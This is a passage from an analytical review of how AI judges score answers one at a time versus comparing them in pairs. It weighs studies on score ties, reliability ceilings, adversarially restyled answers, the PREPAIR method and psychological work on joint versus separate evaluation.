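The more likely problem is that the scores bunch together. If a judge spread its scores evenly and independently over 20 values, two answers would tie 5% of the time, but Landesberg observed ties in 67% of all the pairs. Good answers to the same prompt naturally get similar scores, but the gap between 5% and 67% is still very large.

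Averaging repeated scores broke most of the ties but improved the judge's picks only a little. On 500 of the prompts, Landesberg had the judge score each answer five times. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but the share of correct picks rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. This favours comparison, since it suggests that seeing the answers together gives the judge information that repeated scoring doesn't. Wang and colleagues had more success breaking ties with expected scores.

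### Where the reference labels come from

All of these percentages depend on the reference labels, which Landesberg describes only as scores stored by an earlier pipeline. That pipeline appears to be the one in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which used 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and the same five kinds of answer. In that paper, GPT-5 scored the quality of each answer from 0 to 100. The reference labels are therefore almost certainly a model's scores, even though Chatbot Arena is best known for human votes.

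This limits what we can conclude from the 61.2%. It measures agreement with GPT-5's scores, so if GPT-5 scored an answer higher because of its confident tone, a comparison that made the same mistake would count as correct. The labels are also pointwise scores, and they tied on only 16.1% of pairs, so a model can evidently score answers one at a time and still distinguish most of them.

If GPT-5 produced both the labels and the scores under test, it is also strange that the scores captured only 21% of the gain. In the 40-prompt test, GPT-5's scores captured 79.8%. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, scoring captured 69.4% with GPT-5.2 and 43.6% with the much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini.

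One possible explanation is that the main scores came from a different model. Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-4.1-nano as their inexpensive judge and ran it at temperature 0, the setting that makes output most repeatable. They note that GPT-5 did not offer this setting, yet Landesberg's later paper lists it for GPT-5. In a separate test against labels from GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1-nano had a correlation of 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, close to the main judge's 0.47 and 0.27.

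Neither paper confirms this guess, and Landesberg states that the same version of GPT-5 did both the scoring and the comparing. But if the guess is right, the test on 7,000 pairs set a small model's scores against a large model's comparisons, and the rise from 21.1% to 61.2% would reflect the better judge as well as the format. The size of the gain remains uncertain until someone repeats the test with fresh scores from a named model.

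### Pairs with a known better answer

Other studies avoid the problem with the labels by using pairs in which one answer is better by construction. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges can tell when an assistant makes proper use of what a user said earlier. In one case, the user first insists on a fully online degree, later accepts a hybrid one because their working hours change, and then asks for recommendations. The good response includes hybrid programmes, and the bad one still leaves them out. A language model wrote both responses, and the researchers required each pair to be similar in style, completeness and factual accuracy, so tone should matter little.

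Five judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, assessed 403 such pairs. When they scored each response from 1 to 5, the good one got the higher score in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%. When they compared the two directly, they picked the good one 89.0% of the time and gave the same verdict in both presentation orders for 90.5% of pairs.

When scoring fails, it usually produces a tie, as it did on a third of the pairs. It put the bad response ahead in only 1.1% of pairs, whereas comparison chose the bad response in 11.0%. Comparison is still better for a system that must choose, since breaking the ties at random would bring scoring to about 81% accuracy. But a system that can leave a case undecided, or pass it to a person, might reasonably prefer scoring because it so rarely picks the wrong response.

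Liu and colleagues don't regard the 89.0% as evidence that the judges understand the task. Putting the responses side by side shows the judge which detail to look at, in this case whether hybrid programmes appear. An assistant's user sees only one response, and a judge that needs the comparison may not notice what is wrong with a response shown alone.

Several studies find the same advantage in mathematics and programming, where a solution is right or wrong. In *$V_1$* (2026), a model generates many solutions and judges them. In one experiment, it repeatedly merged its solutions into new ones, using its verdicts as a guide. Accuracy reached 93.3% when the model compared solutions, but when it scored them pointwise, progress was slower than with no judging at all for the same running time. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) reports that a weaker model can often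 tell which of two solutions from a stronger model is better, even if it struggles to tell whether either one is correct.

A judge may do better when it sees more than two answers at once. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) had a model choose among 128 candidates by scoring them in groups of four. On a budget equal to three rounds of pointwise scoring, this worked better than scoring each candidate separately or running a tournament of pairs. The study attributes part of the gain to the model being able to compare candidates in the same prompt. So the benefit seems to come from seeing alternatives, which a judge can do while still giving scores.

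### Why more test items don't help a single judge

The argument so far is about choosing between individual answers. A leaderboard averages over many prompts, which cancels much of the random error. In Landesberg and Narayan's data, the inexpensive judge's raw scores ranked pairs of systems correctly 90.9% of the time, even though the same kind of score is a poor guide to the best answer for one prompt.

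Comparison may have an advantage here too, for a different reason. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, argues that averaging over prompts doesn't remove the error caused by a particular judge's liking for a particular system. Suppose one system writes in bullet points, another writes in paragraphs, and the judge likes bullet points. Luck may hide that preference over ten prompts, but the average over ten thousand reflects it very precisely.

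The argument uses generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement that splits the variation in test scores by source. Let $\sigma_s^2$ be the variance due to real differences between systems, as the whole panel of judges sees them. Three other sources interfere with measuring it:

- $\sigma_{si}^2$ is the variance that arises because some systems do better on some test items.
- $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance that arises because some judges favour some systems.
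- $\sigma_{sij}^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ cover preferences specific to one judge and one item, and random variation between repeated runs.

The difficulty of an item and the strictness of a judge drop out, because every system faces the same items and judges. With $n_i$ items, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ runs, the error variance of a system's average is

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j} + \frac{1}{n_i}\left(\sigma_{si}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{sij}^2 + \sigma_e^2/n_r}{n_j}\right)$$

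Reliability is the share of the variation in those averages that comes from real differences:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}$$

Now use one judge, so $n_j = 1$, and let the number of items grow without limit. Everything in the brackets is divided by $n_i$, so that part of the error goes to zero. The first term doesn't contain $n_i$, so it stays at $\sigma_{sj}^2$. This gives the single-judge ceiling:

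$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

If the variance in a judge's preferences for particular systems is a quarter of the variance in the systems' real quality, reliability cannot exceed 1/1.25, or 0.8, which is the conventional minimum for a reliable test. Only adding judges can raise it further. Anand acknowledges that the algebra is standard; the paper's contribution is to measure these variances for benchmarks that researchers use.

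For the pointwise measurements, nine judges each scored the answers three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The answers came from 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) on three public benchmarks. A fourth set of questions, which Anand had selected because systems answered them differently, used a slightly different group of systems. Six judges were current models. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an older model, and a duplicate of a current model run through another provider.

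| Test items | Ceiling, six current judges | Ceiling, all nine judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 0.600 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 0.706 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 0.792 |
| Anand's selected items | 0.929 | 0.746 |

With the current judges, three of the four sets exceed 0.8. On MT-Bench, a single judge can't reach that level with any number of items. Anand estimates that it would take five judges with 30 items each, or the nine-judge panel with 25 items.

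The scoring instructions also matter. When Anand replaced the general 0-to-5 rubric with MT-Bench's prompt, which uses a 1-to-10 scale and supplies reference answers for technical questions, the ceiling for a matched panel of eight judges rose from 0.623 to 0.798. So part of the weakness of pointwise scoring comes from poorly specified instructions.

Human raters have the same problem. On a set of summaries that both people and language models rated, judges' preferences for particular systems varied 0.07 to 0.13 times as much as system quality among the models, and 0.34 times as much among human experts. Those ratios imply ceilings of 0.88 to 0.93 for the models and 0.75 for the experts.

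### The ceiling for comparisons

Anand then repeated the measurement with comparisons. Four judges compared each of 12 systems with one fixed opponent, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 items, in both orders and twice over. After the removal of incomplete data, 11 systems and 19 items remained. The variance between systems was 0.0801 and the variance from judges favouring particular systems was 0.0011, in units of win rate, which gives

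$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{0.0801}{0.0801 + 0.0011} = 0.986$$

By this estimate, one judge is enough, since it reaches a reliability of 0.93 with 24 items. Anand concludes that the low ceiling is "a property of pointwise rubric scoring, not of LLM judging as such".

The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the ceiling runs from 0.934 to 1.000. The systems also ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4-mini, and judges will agree more when systems are that uneven. Without the 2023 models, the estimates are 0.954 and 0.974, depending on which answer came first, and the lower end of the interval is 0.824. That is above the pointwise ceilings of up to 0.798 but below the other three, which are 0.829, 0.918 and 0.929 with current judges, although Anand writes that the lower bounds exceed every pointwise ceiling in the study. The advantage over a good pointwise test may therefore be small, and for the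 narrower range of systems the data don't rule out no advantage at all.

A fairer comparison would use pointwise scores for the same 11 systems, from the same judges on the same items. Anand doesn't report this comparison, so the difference between 0.986 and the pointwise ceilings combines the effect of the format with the effects of the systems and judges.

Some of the improvement may also come from removing the scale rather than from better judgement. Suppose one judge gives two systems average scores of 3.0 and 4.0, and another gives them 3.4 and 3.6. Both rank the systems the same way, but the first spreads its scores more widely, and the formula counts that as disagreement about the systems. Judges can't differ in this way when they compare answers directly. This helps anyone who needs a ranking, although standardising each judge's scores might provide some of the same benefit without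 extra judging.

One judge can miss small improvements even when the ceiling is high. Anand's formula for the smallest detectable difference between two systems, with one judge and unlimited items, is $1.96\sqrt{2\sigma_{sj}^2}$. For the comparisons this is $1.96\sqrt{0.0022}$, or 9.2 percentage points of win rate. The reliability is high only because the systems differed by much more than that, with win rates from 10% to 87%. Among 53 improvements in win rate that Anand collected from published papers, the median was 7.0 points. With 805 items, the number in AlpacaEval 2, the smallest detectable difference is 9.8 points. Anand blames the number of items, but adding more could lower this only to 9.2 points, whereas adding a second judge would lower it to 7.1.

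Comparison also introduces an error that pointwise scoring avoids. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. That is more than the median published improvement, so a study that always puts its own system first could report a gain due entirely to position. The effect varied between systems and reached 25 points for one of them, so subtracting a constant won't remove it. The 0.986 figure comes from running the comparisons in both orders, which corrects for position but doubles the number of calls.

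### Agreement on rankings and on single verdicts

Anand's result concerns rankings of whole systems, and judges can agree on those while disagreeing about many individual pairs. Zarei and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement in their study of summaries, combining the two orders of each comparison and allowing a verdict of "Equal". On single pairs, Cohen's kappa between any two of their four judges was between 0.29 and 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet the four judges ranked the systems that wrote the summaries in broadly the same order. The stability of comparisons is therefore more useful for a leaderboard than for best-of-n selection, where each choice depends on a few verdicts about a single prompt.

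Agreement among judges also doesn't show that they are right. If all four of Anand's judges favored confident prose equally, that preference would count as a real difference between systems and would raise the ceiling. Length probably has a similar effect. In the pointwise data from the public benchmarks, answer length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems.

Anand tested how reliability relates to accuracy on the summaries that human experts had rated, again with pointwise scores. Going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. The rank correlation with the experts rose much less, from 0.596 to 0.710. The judges identified the experts' three best systems in 23% to 32% of cases, compared with 18.8% by chance, and neither more judges nor more items improved that rate.

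## The case for choosing by the material or combining the formats

Tripathi and colleagues restyled answers to mislead a judge, whereas Landesberg used mostly ordinary answers, so each could be right about the material they tested. Jeong and colleagues tested the same judges on both kinds of answers. Pairwise comparison agreed with people more often on ordinary answers, while pointwise scoring did better on answers that looked good but disobeyed the instruction. Jeong and colleagues conclude that neither format is better in general and propose a way to combine them.

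The ordinary answers come from MT-Bench pairs, with 1,131 human verdicts. The deceptive answers come from LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs in which one answer follows the user's instruction and the other doesn't. Of these pairs, 319 are adversarial, meaning the bad answer has some superficial appeal, such as a more engaging tone. The table gives the percentage of model verdicts that matched the human label.

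| Judge | MT-Bench, scoring | MT-Bench, comparison | LLMBar adversarial, scoring | LLMBar adversarial, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

All four judges did better with comparison on MT-Bench and with scoring on LLMBar. Scoring's lead on LLMBar was 16 points with GPT-3.5 and 10 with GPT-4o-mini, but only 2 with GPT-4o, the strongest judge, or six pairs out of 319. Almost all of that lead comes from 46 pairs that the benchmark's makers wrote by hand, where scoring got five more right. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results give little reason to expect a large advantage for scoring with current judges, at least against the kind of deception in LLMBar.

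### How the deceptive pairs were chosen

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built LLMBar because earlier test sets relied on preferences that people often disagree about. Human annotators agreed 66% of the time on one of those sets, AlpacaFarm, while experts agreed 94% of the time on LLMBar.

Most of the bad answers are good answers to a different instruction. In 134 of the adversarial pairs, the bad answer was written for a similar instruction from the same dataset. The good answer came from a weak model and the bad one from a stronger model or a person, so the bad one tended to read better. For another 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote an altered version of the instruction, and ChatGPT's answer to that version served as the bad answer. GPT-4 also wrote 47 answers that were meant to look good but be wrong or unhelpful.

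The researchers then had four ChatGPT-based judges compare the answers in each candidate pair in both orders, and dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. This filter biases the test against comparison. If the two formats were equally accurate but made their mistakes on different pairs, scoring would still look better on the remaining pairs, because only mistakes in comparison determined which pairs were kept. The bias should be strongest for models closely related to ChatGPT, and GPT-3.5 does have the largest gap between the formats. But Llama-3.1-8B, from a different company, also did much worse with comparison (48.6%) than with scoring (61.4%), so either its mistakes overlap with ChatGPT's or the filter isn't the whole explanation.

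LLMBar's other 100 pairs, which did not go through this filter, came from existing preference data that Zeng and colleagues edited until one answer was objectively better. On these pairs, the two formats were about equally accurate. GPT-4o was right on 96% of the pairs with scoring and 97% with comparison, GPT-4 on 93% and 95%, and GPT-3.5 on 81% and 82%. The gap was larger only for GPT-4o-mini, which was right on 91% with scoring and 87% with comparison.

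### Ties on ordinary answers

Although the formats did almost equally well on those 100 pairs, comparison did much better on MT-Bench, probably in part because of how Jeong and colleagues counted ties. On MT-Bench, where a tie is a possible verdict, the scoring judge gave each answer a whole number from 1 to 5. Equal numbers counted as a tie, which was wrong if the human had named a winner. On LLMBar, which has no ties, Jeong and colleagues used expected scores, which are rarely equal.

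GPT-4o's results suggest that this matters a lot. Its scores on MT-Bench agreed with people less often than those of the weaker GPT-4o-mini (52.3% against 61.7%), yet it was the most accurate scorer on LLMBar. Frequent ties would explain its low agreement on MT-Bench better than poor judgement would.

Jeong and colleagues also tested 358 chat pairs from RewardBench, using expected scores. Comparison still did better than scoring with every judge, but GPT-4o's gap was 3.6 points (93.9% against 90.2%), compared with 17 points on MT-Bench. The answers were also different, so ties may not explain the whole drop. Comparison's real advantage on ordinary pairs is therefore likely to be modest for a strong judge. The gap was larger for GPT-3.5, which got 88.0% with comparison and 75.7% with scoring.

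Comparison can thus help a weak judge more than a strong one on ordinary answers, but also hurt it more on deceptive ones. With scoring, GPT-3.5 was right on 52% of the adversarial pairs, which is close to chance, so its scores were hardly robust. They looked good only because its comparisons were wrong most of the time. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) found a similar weakness in small models judging the quality of reasoning, which fell to near-random guessing when scoring but remained stable when comparing. However, the study measured accuracy for scoring and ranking quality for comparison, so the size of the difference is unclear.

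Scoring can also do better than comparison on ordinary material if many of the pairs are equal in quality. Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, tested 12 open-weight judges on replies to hateful posts and found neither format consistently better. On whether a reply makes specific and coherent arguments, Qwen2.5-72B reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.25 with the expert labels when it compared replies and 0.35 when the researchers converted its scores into preferences. Mixtral 8×7B reached 0.07 with comparisons and 0.34 with converted scores.

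These labels favour scoring, because the researchers derived them from the experts' separate scores and about half the labels are ties. None of the judges agreed closely with the experts in either format. When comparing pairs, two judges reached a kappa of 0.76 with each other but no more than 0.21 with the experts.

### Analysing the answers separately

Jeong and colleagues examined whether a pairwise judge misses the flaw in a bad answer or identifies it and prefers the answer anyway. They had GPT-3.5 list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, then read its explanations for 100 wrong verdicts on adversarial pairs. In 64 of them, GPT-3.5 had correctly described the bad answer's flaw.

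This suggests that the final choice is often the problem. However, the prompt required the judge to list weaknesses for both answers, so it may have listed flaws that seemed unimportant. Some of the labels are also debatable. One instruction asks for a witty headline summarising a report that eating spinach can increase intelligence. The label favours "Spinach: The New Brain Food, or Just Another Leafy Green?" over "Spinach It To Win: Eating Spinach Can Boost Your Brain Power!" The judge chose the second, and its objection that the first doesn't mention the finding seems reasonable.

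The researchers' remedy is PREPAIR, short for pointwise reasoning within pairwise evaluation. It keeps the answers apart until the judge has analysed each one:

1. The judge reads the instruction and answer A, and writes a brief assessment that identifies any critical drawbacks. It gives no score.
2. In a separate call, it does the same for answer B.
3. It then reads the instruction, both answers and both assessments, and names the better answer.

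In one adversarial pair, the user asks for an example of artificial intelligence. Answer A lists several applications, including self-driving cars, facial recognition and voice assistants, while answer B describes a robotic vacuum cleaner. When GPT-3.5 analysed the answers together, it preferred A for its breadth and criticised B for lack of variety. When it analysed A alone, it noted that the user had asked for a single example, and it chose B in the final step.

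Jeong and colleagues included a useful control, in which the judge writes the same two assessments in one call with both answers in view. If the control did as well as PREPAIR, the benefit would come from writing the assessments and not from separating the answers. These are the results on the adversarial pairs, in per cent:

| Judge | Comparison | Control | PREPAIR | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
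| GPT-3.5 | 36.1 | 37.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.8 | 43.3 | 53.6 | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 61.4 | 70.8 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0 | 68.7 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 77.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 86.2 | 86.2 | 87.8 |

Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's 10-point gain comes from the separation, while the control accounts for more than half of Llama-3.1-8B's gain. On average, PREPAIR raised comparison accuracy by 11 percentage points. The paper reports a 24.48% improvement because it averages relative gains, counting GPT-3.5's rise from 36.1% to 54.2% as 50%.

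The case for PREPAIR is weaker if the alternative is scoring. It clearly beat scoring only with Llama-3.1-8B and did slightly worse with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so someone who knows that the answers are deceptive could simply score them. PREPAIR is more useful when the material is unknown, because it kept most of comparison's advantage on MT-Bench. There it did about 3 points worse than plain comparison with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, and about the same with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, its net gain over plain comparison was one verdict on each benchmark, which hardly justifies the extra calls.

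PREPAIR takes three calls for a single pair, but the judge can reuse its assessments of individual answers. Comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 calls with ordinary pairwise judging. PREPAIR takes 55 if the system stores the ten assessments, and 135 if the judge writes them again for every pair. Its comparison calls are also longer than ordinary ones because they include the assessments.

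A simpler method worked about as well with GPT-3.5. The judge listed criteria for the particular instruction before comparing the answers, and its accuracy on the adversarial pairs was 53.9%. Combining the criteria with PREPAIR raised accuracy to 58.3%. Listing criteria is therefore another way, besides separating the answers, to direct a judge's attention to the instruction.

Combining the formats doesn't necessarily show what is wrong with a response, either. Liu and colleagues point out that neither a low score nor a lost comparison shows whether an assistant used too little or too much of what it knows about the user, so they added a verdict in which the judge classifies the response as using too little, too much or the right amount. PREPAIR's written assessments might contain the same information, but someone would still have to extract it.

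### Qualities that are hard to judge alone

Jeong and colleagues relate their findings to experiments in which people with too much information rely on superficial features. This could explain why comparison can make judgments worse, but not why it can also improve them. Psychologists who study joint and separate evaluation have an explanation for both effects.

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but those who saw only one offered more if it was the one that looked new.

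Hsee's explanation is that few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. The evaluability hypothesis generalises this to say that hard-to-evaluate attributes, where people can't tell how good a value is without a comparison, carry more weight when people see the options together than when they see them separately.

A simple weighted sum shows how a preference can reverse. Let $\Delta_h$ and $\Delta_e$ be one answer's advantage over another on a hard-to-evaluate attribute and an easy one, and let $w_h$ and $w_e$ be the weights:

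$$D = w_h \Delta_h + w_e \Delta_e$$

The answer wins if $D$ is positive. Suppose it is better on the hard attribute ($\Delta_h = 1$) and worse on the easy one ($\Delta_e = -0.5$), and that the easy attribute always has a weight of 1. If the hard attribute has a weight of 0.1 in separate evaluation and 0.8 in a comparison, $D$ is −0.4 in the first case and +0.3 in the second. These numbers are invented, but any similar shift in weight would have the same effect.

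Comparison gives the hard attribute more weight, so the hypothesis predicts that it helps when that attribute matters for the task and harms when it doesn't. The reversal corrects an error if the hard attribute is thorough coverage of the topic and the easy one is a spelling mistake, but it introduces an error if the hard attribute is a confident tone and the easy one is a broken formatting rule.

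This fits both camps' results fairly well. In the experiments by Tripathi and colleagues, a judge could check a formatting rule without seeing another answer. Landesberg's judge scored answers from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, using a prompt that did not explain what any of the numbers meant. Completeness in particular is hard to judge without seeing what else an answer could have included.

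Judging items separately leads to its own mistakes. Hsee (1998) found that people would pay more for 7 ounces of ice cream overflowing a small cup than for 8 ounces in a large, partly empty one, but only when they saw one serving at a time. They went by how full the cup was, which was easy to judge but less important than the amount. A model that scores answers one at a time could make a similar mistake if it rewarded a short, tidy answer and failed to detect that half of the topic was missing.

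Giving people a reference point can remove the reversal without a side-by-side comparison. Hsee's 1996 paper also includes an experiment with CD players, one with better sound and the other with room for more discs. The description gave the sound quality as a distortion figure that few participants could interpret. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers in dollars:

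| Information about distortion | Better sound, seen together | More discs, seen together | Better sound, seen alone | More discs, seen alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 228 | 204 | 212 | 256 |
| Figure and the range on the market | 222 | 186 | 222 | 177 |

Once participants knew the range, they preferred the better sound in both conditions. In another experiment, students rated a university applicant from 0 to 10 based on the applicant's score on an unfamiliar test. The average rating was 5.1 for a score of 1,100 and only 5.8 for a score of 1,400. When students knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3. Without a reference point, the ratings bunched in the middle, much as language model judges' scores often do.

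A rubric that describes each score level might also make thoroughness easier for a scoring judge to assess, without placing a more confident answer next to the one being scored. Anand's finding that a more detailed scoring prompt raised the single-judge ceiling is consistent with this, but Anand didn't test whether the prompt brought scores closer to the results of pairwise comparisons.

Hsee's evaluability hypothesis applies to language models only by analogy. Hsee identified which attributes were hard to evaluate by asking participants how well they understood them. Tone may not be hard for a language model to evaluate in a single answer, since its training data includes enough text to establish how confident a typical answer sounds. If so, the hypothesis doesn't explain why tone gets more weight in comparisons.

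The two judging formats also differ in the response they require, since a pointwise judge gives a score and a pairwise judge makes a choice. In Hsee's experiments, participants named a price in both conditions. Hsee and colleagues warn that a difference in response type can reverse preferences by itself. In one experiment they describe, people saw the same products side by side and favoured the cheaper ones when choosing, but the better ones when rating. To separate this effect from that of seeing the answers together, researchers could have a language model score two answers in one prompt, as Kargi and Salinas did, and compare those scores with the ones it gives each answer alone.

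### Comparisons for order, ratings for level

Another way to combine the formats is to use comparisons to order items and ratings to set the scale. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with human experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. Fifteen specialists, five for each of three categories, judged 150 Chinese paintings on brushwork, colour, composition, mood and overall quality. They first rated each painting from 1 to 5, then compared pairs of the same paintings after a two-day break.

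The experts agreed more closely when comparing than when rating. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Differences in how the experts used the scale weakened the ratings, and the experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65.

Some of this advantage comes from having more data, since each expert gave a painting one rating per quality but compared it with about 24 others. But more data isn't the whole explanation, because comparison still did better when the researchers converted the ratings into preferences and checked agreement on individual pairs, with a kappa of 0.373 against 0.306. The experts had also already seen the paintings when they began comparing them, which may have helped.

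To combine the judgements, Zhao and colleagues computed Elo ratings from the comparisons. For each category and quality, they also chose three to six anchors, which were paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on. After every pass through the comparisons, they pulled the anchors' Elo ratings back towards the levels that the experts had given them. Finally, they converted each painting's Elo rating $q$ to the five-point scale:

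$$\text{score} = 1 + \frac{4}{1 + e^{-(aq+b)}}$$

They fitted $a$ and $b$ to the anchors, so a painting's position depends mainly on comparisons, while the meaning of a 2 or a 4 comes from the ratings. As a check, they repeated the process with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.16 points with the anchors and 0.28 without them. This shows that the anchors stabilise the scale, though the scores could still be wrong.

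The experts' comparisons took about 108 hours in total, while their ratings took about 7. One expert's comparisons took about 7 hours and produced rankings that correlated at 0.860 with those from all five experts' comparisons. Ratings from three experts took about an hour and a half in total and correlated at 0.910 with the rankings from all five experts' ratings. The two correlations use different reference rankings, but they suggest that someone with a small budget might do better to hire more raters than to switch to comparisons.

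Zhao and colleagues then applied the same idea to Qwen3-VL-8B, an AI judge that can assess images. The model compared every pair in a pool of 50 paintings, then compared each of about 3,000 other paintings with ten from the pool. This took about 31,000 comparisons, whereas comparing every possible pair would have taken about 4.5 million. The researchers turned the results into scores and trained the model to reproduce the ordering when given one painting at a time.

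The trained judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.709 with the experts' combined scores, up from 0.504 before training. Training on the model's own direct scores gave only 0.557. The combined scores favour comparison because they were based largely on comparisons. The trained judge's correlation with the experts' average ratings was only 0.621. Gemini-3.1-Pro, a much stronger model, reached 0.746 on the combined scores with ordinary pointwise scoring, so using a better judge can help more than combining the formats.

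Training a pointwise judge on comparisons moves the computation they require from use to training. It also helps when there is only one candidate, as when a judge has to approve each step of a task as it happens. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) trains pointwise judges on ordinary scoring examples and on pairs built from those examples, in which the judge has to say which response satisfies the criterion. In use, the trained judge still evaluates one response at a time.

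## Is pointwise scoring robust, or too coarse to notice?

Tripathi and colleagues count the low reversal rate in favour of pointwise scoring. That rate could mean that the judge is unaffected by tone, or that whole-number scores are too coarse to reflect tone or small differences in quality. When two responses get the same score, there is no preference to reverse.

### A judge that rounds

A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows how coarseness can pass for robustness. Suppose a judge perceives each answer as having a value $v$, which is its quality $q$ plus whatever a distractor adds, $d$:

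$$v = q + d$$

In a comparison, the judge picks the answer with the higher $v$. When scoring, it rounds $v$ to the nearest whole point. Answer A has a quality of 5.8 and answer B a quality of 5.6. Rewriting B to be more assertive adds 0.4 to its perceived value and nothing to its quality.

| | Perceived value of A | Perceived value of B | Comparison | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 5.8 | 5.6 | A wins | 6 and 6 |
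| After the rewrite | 5.8 | 6.0 | B wins | 6 and 6 |

Because only the comparison reverses, a reversal rate would count this pair as a failure for comparison and a success for scoring. But A is the better answer throughout, and the judge picks it once when comparing the answers but never gives it the higher score.

In this model, a distractor that raises B's score by one point or less can't reverse the rounded result. For a reversal, B has to go from at least one whole point below A to at least one above it, so its rounded score must rise by at least two, which takes a shift of more than one point in the unrounded score. A smaller shift can still change the result. If A rounds to 6 and B starts at 5.4, adding 0.4 to B's score turns a 6–5 win for A into a tie. If A is at 5.4 and B at 5.2, the same shift turns a 5–5 tie into a win for B. A measure that counts only switches from one winner to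 the other misses both changes.

Tripathi and colleagues did see about 9% of score-based preferences reverse on MT-Bench. Either some of the restyled answers gained more than a point, or the researchers didn't round the scores in that experiment. Their paper doesn't make clear which happened.

### Hidden or amplified

Two hypotheses could explain why comparisons reverse more often. The hiding hypothesis is that tone influences real judges equally in both formats, as in the model, but rounding hides its influence on the scores. The weighting hypothesis is that tone counts for more when a judge sees the answers side by side, so the judge perceives $q + d$ when it scores but $q + wd$ when it compares, with $w$ greater than 1.

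The hypotheses make different predictions about expected scores, which avoid rounding, and about pairs in which one answer is clearly better.

| | Hiding hypothesis | Weighting hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Expected scores | Reverse about as often as comparisons | Reverse less often than comparisons |
| Pairs with a clear quality gap | Comparison is at least as accurate as scoring | Comparison can be less accurate than scoring |

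The second row follows from how rounding works. If A's rounded score is higher than B's, A's perceived value must be higher too, so under the hiding hypothesis the judge also picks A in a comparison. Comparison therefore gets right every pair that scoring gets right, which makes it at least as accurate as scoring when ties count as misses.

Under the weighting hypothesis, a judge can score two answers in the right order and still pick the worse one in a comparison. Suppose a rule-following answer has a quality of 6.0, a rule-breaking one has 4.6, and assertive wording adds 0.4 to the rule-breaking answer's score. The judge scores them 6 and 5, which is the right order. If a comparison multiplies the effect of the wording by $w = 4$, the judge values the rule-breaking answer at 6.2 and picks it. Real judges are noisy, so a few such contradictions would mean little, but a consistent gap in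 accuracy between the two formats would be hard to explain if coarse scores were only hiding the bias.

### Evidence from ties and from broken rules

Ties are the main evidence that pointwise scores hide differences between answers. Scores tied on more than 80% of the pairs that Tripathi and colleagues had matched for quality. In Landesberg's data, where tied answers often did differ in quality, a direct comparison picked the better one 78.5% of the time, so the judge could evidently detect differences that its scores didn't show. This establishes only that scores hide differences in quality. It is an inference that they hide differences in tone to the same degree.

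Scores can also hide differences when they are near the top of the scale. The answers in Yagubyan's study averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and an answer that already has a 9 or a 10 can't gain much from confident wording.

But coarseness doesn't explain every error in the scores. In the rounding model, a higher score always means a better answer unless a distractor interferes. But when the scores in Landesberg's main test differed, the answer with the higher score was better only 67.6% of the time. Breaking ties isn't always an improvement, either. When Landesberg used answer length to correct the scores of five judges, many ties disappeared and the captured gain rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points, but the share of score differences that favored the better answer fell by 3.7 points.

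The experiment with broken formatting rules favours the weighting hypothesis. Assertive wording made comparisons much less accurate, while scoring stayed about as accurate as before. Tripathi and colleagues' description implies that comparison ended up less accurate than scoring, which hiding alone can't produce.

Jeong and colleagues found the same pattern on the deceptive answers in LLMBar. They used expected scores there, so rounding doesn't explain scoring's lead. Prometheus-v2-7b, a small model trained for judging, judged 48.9% of the pairs correctly with scoring and 39.2% with comparison. It did no better than chance with scoring and worse than chance with comparison, so the deceptive answers must have influenced it more in comparison.

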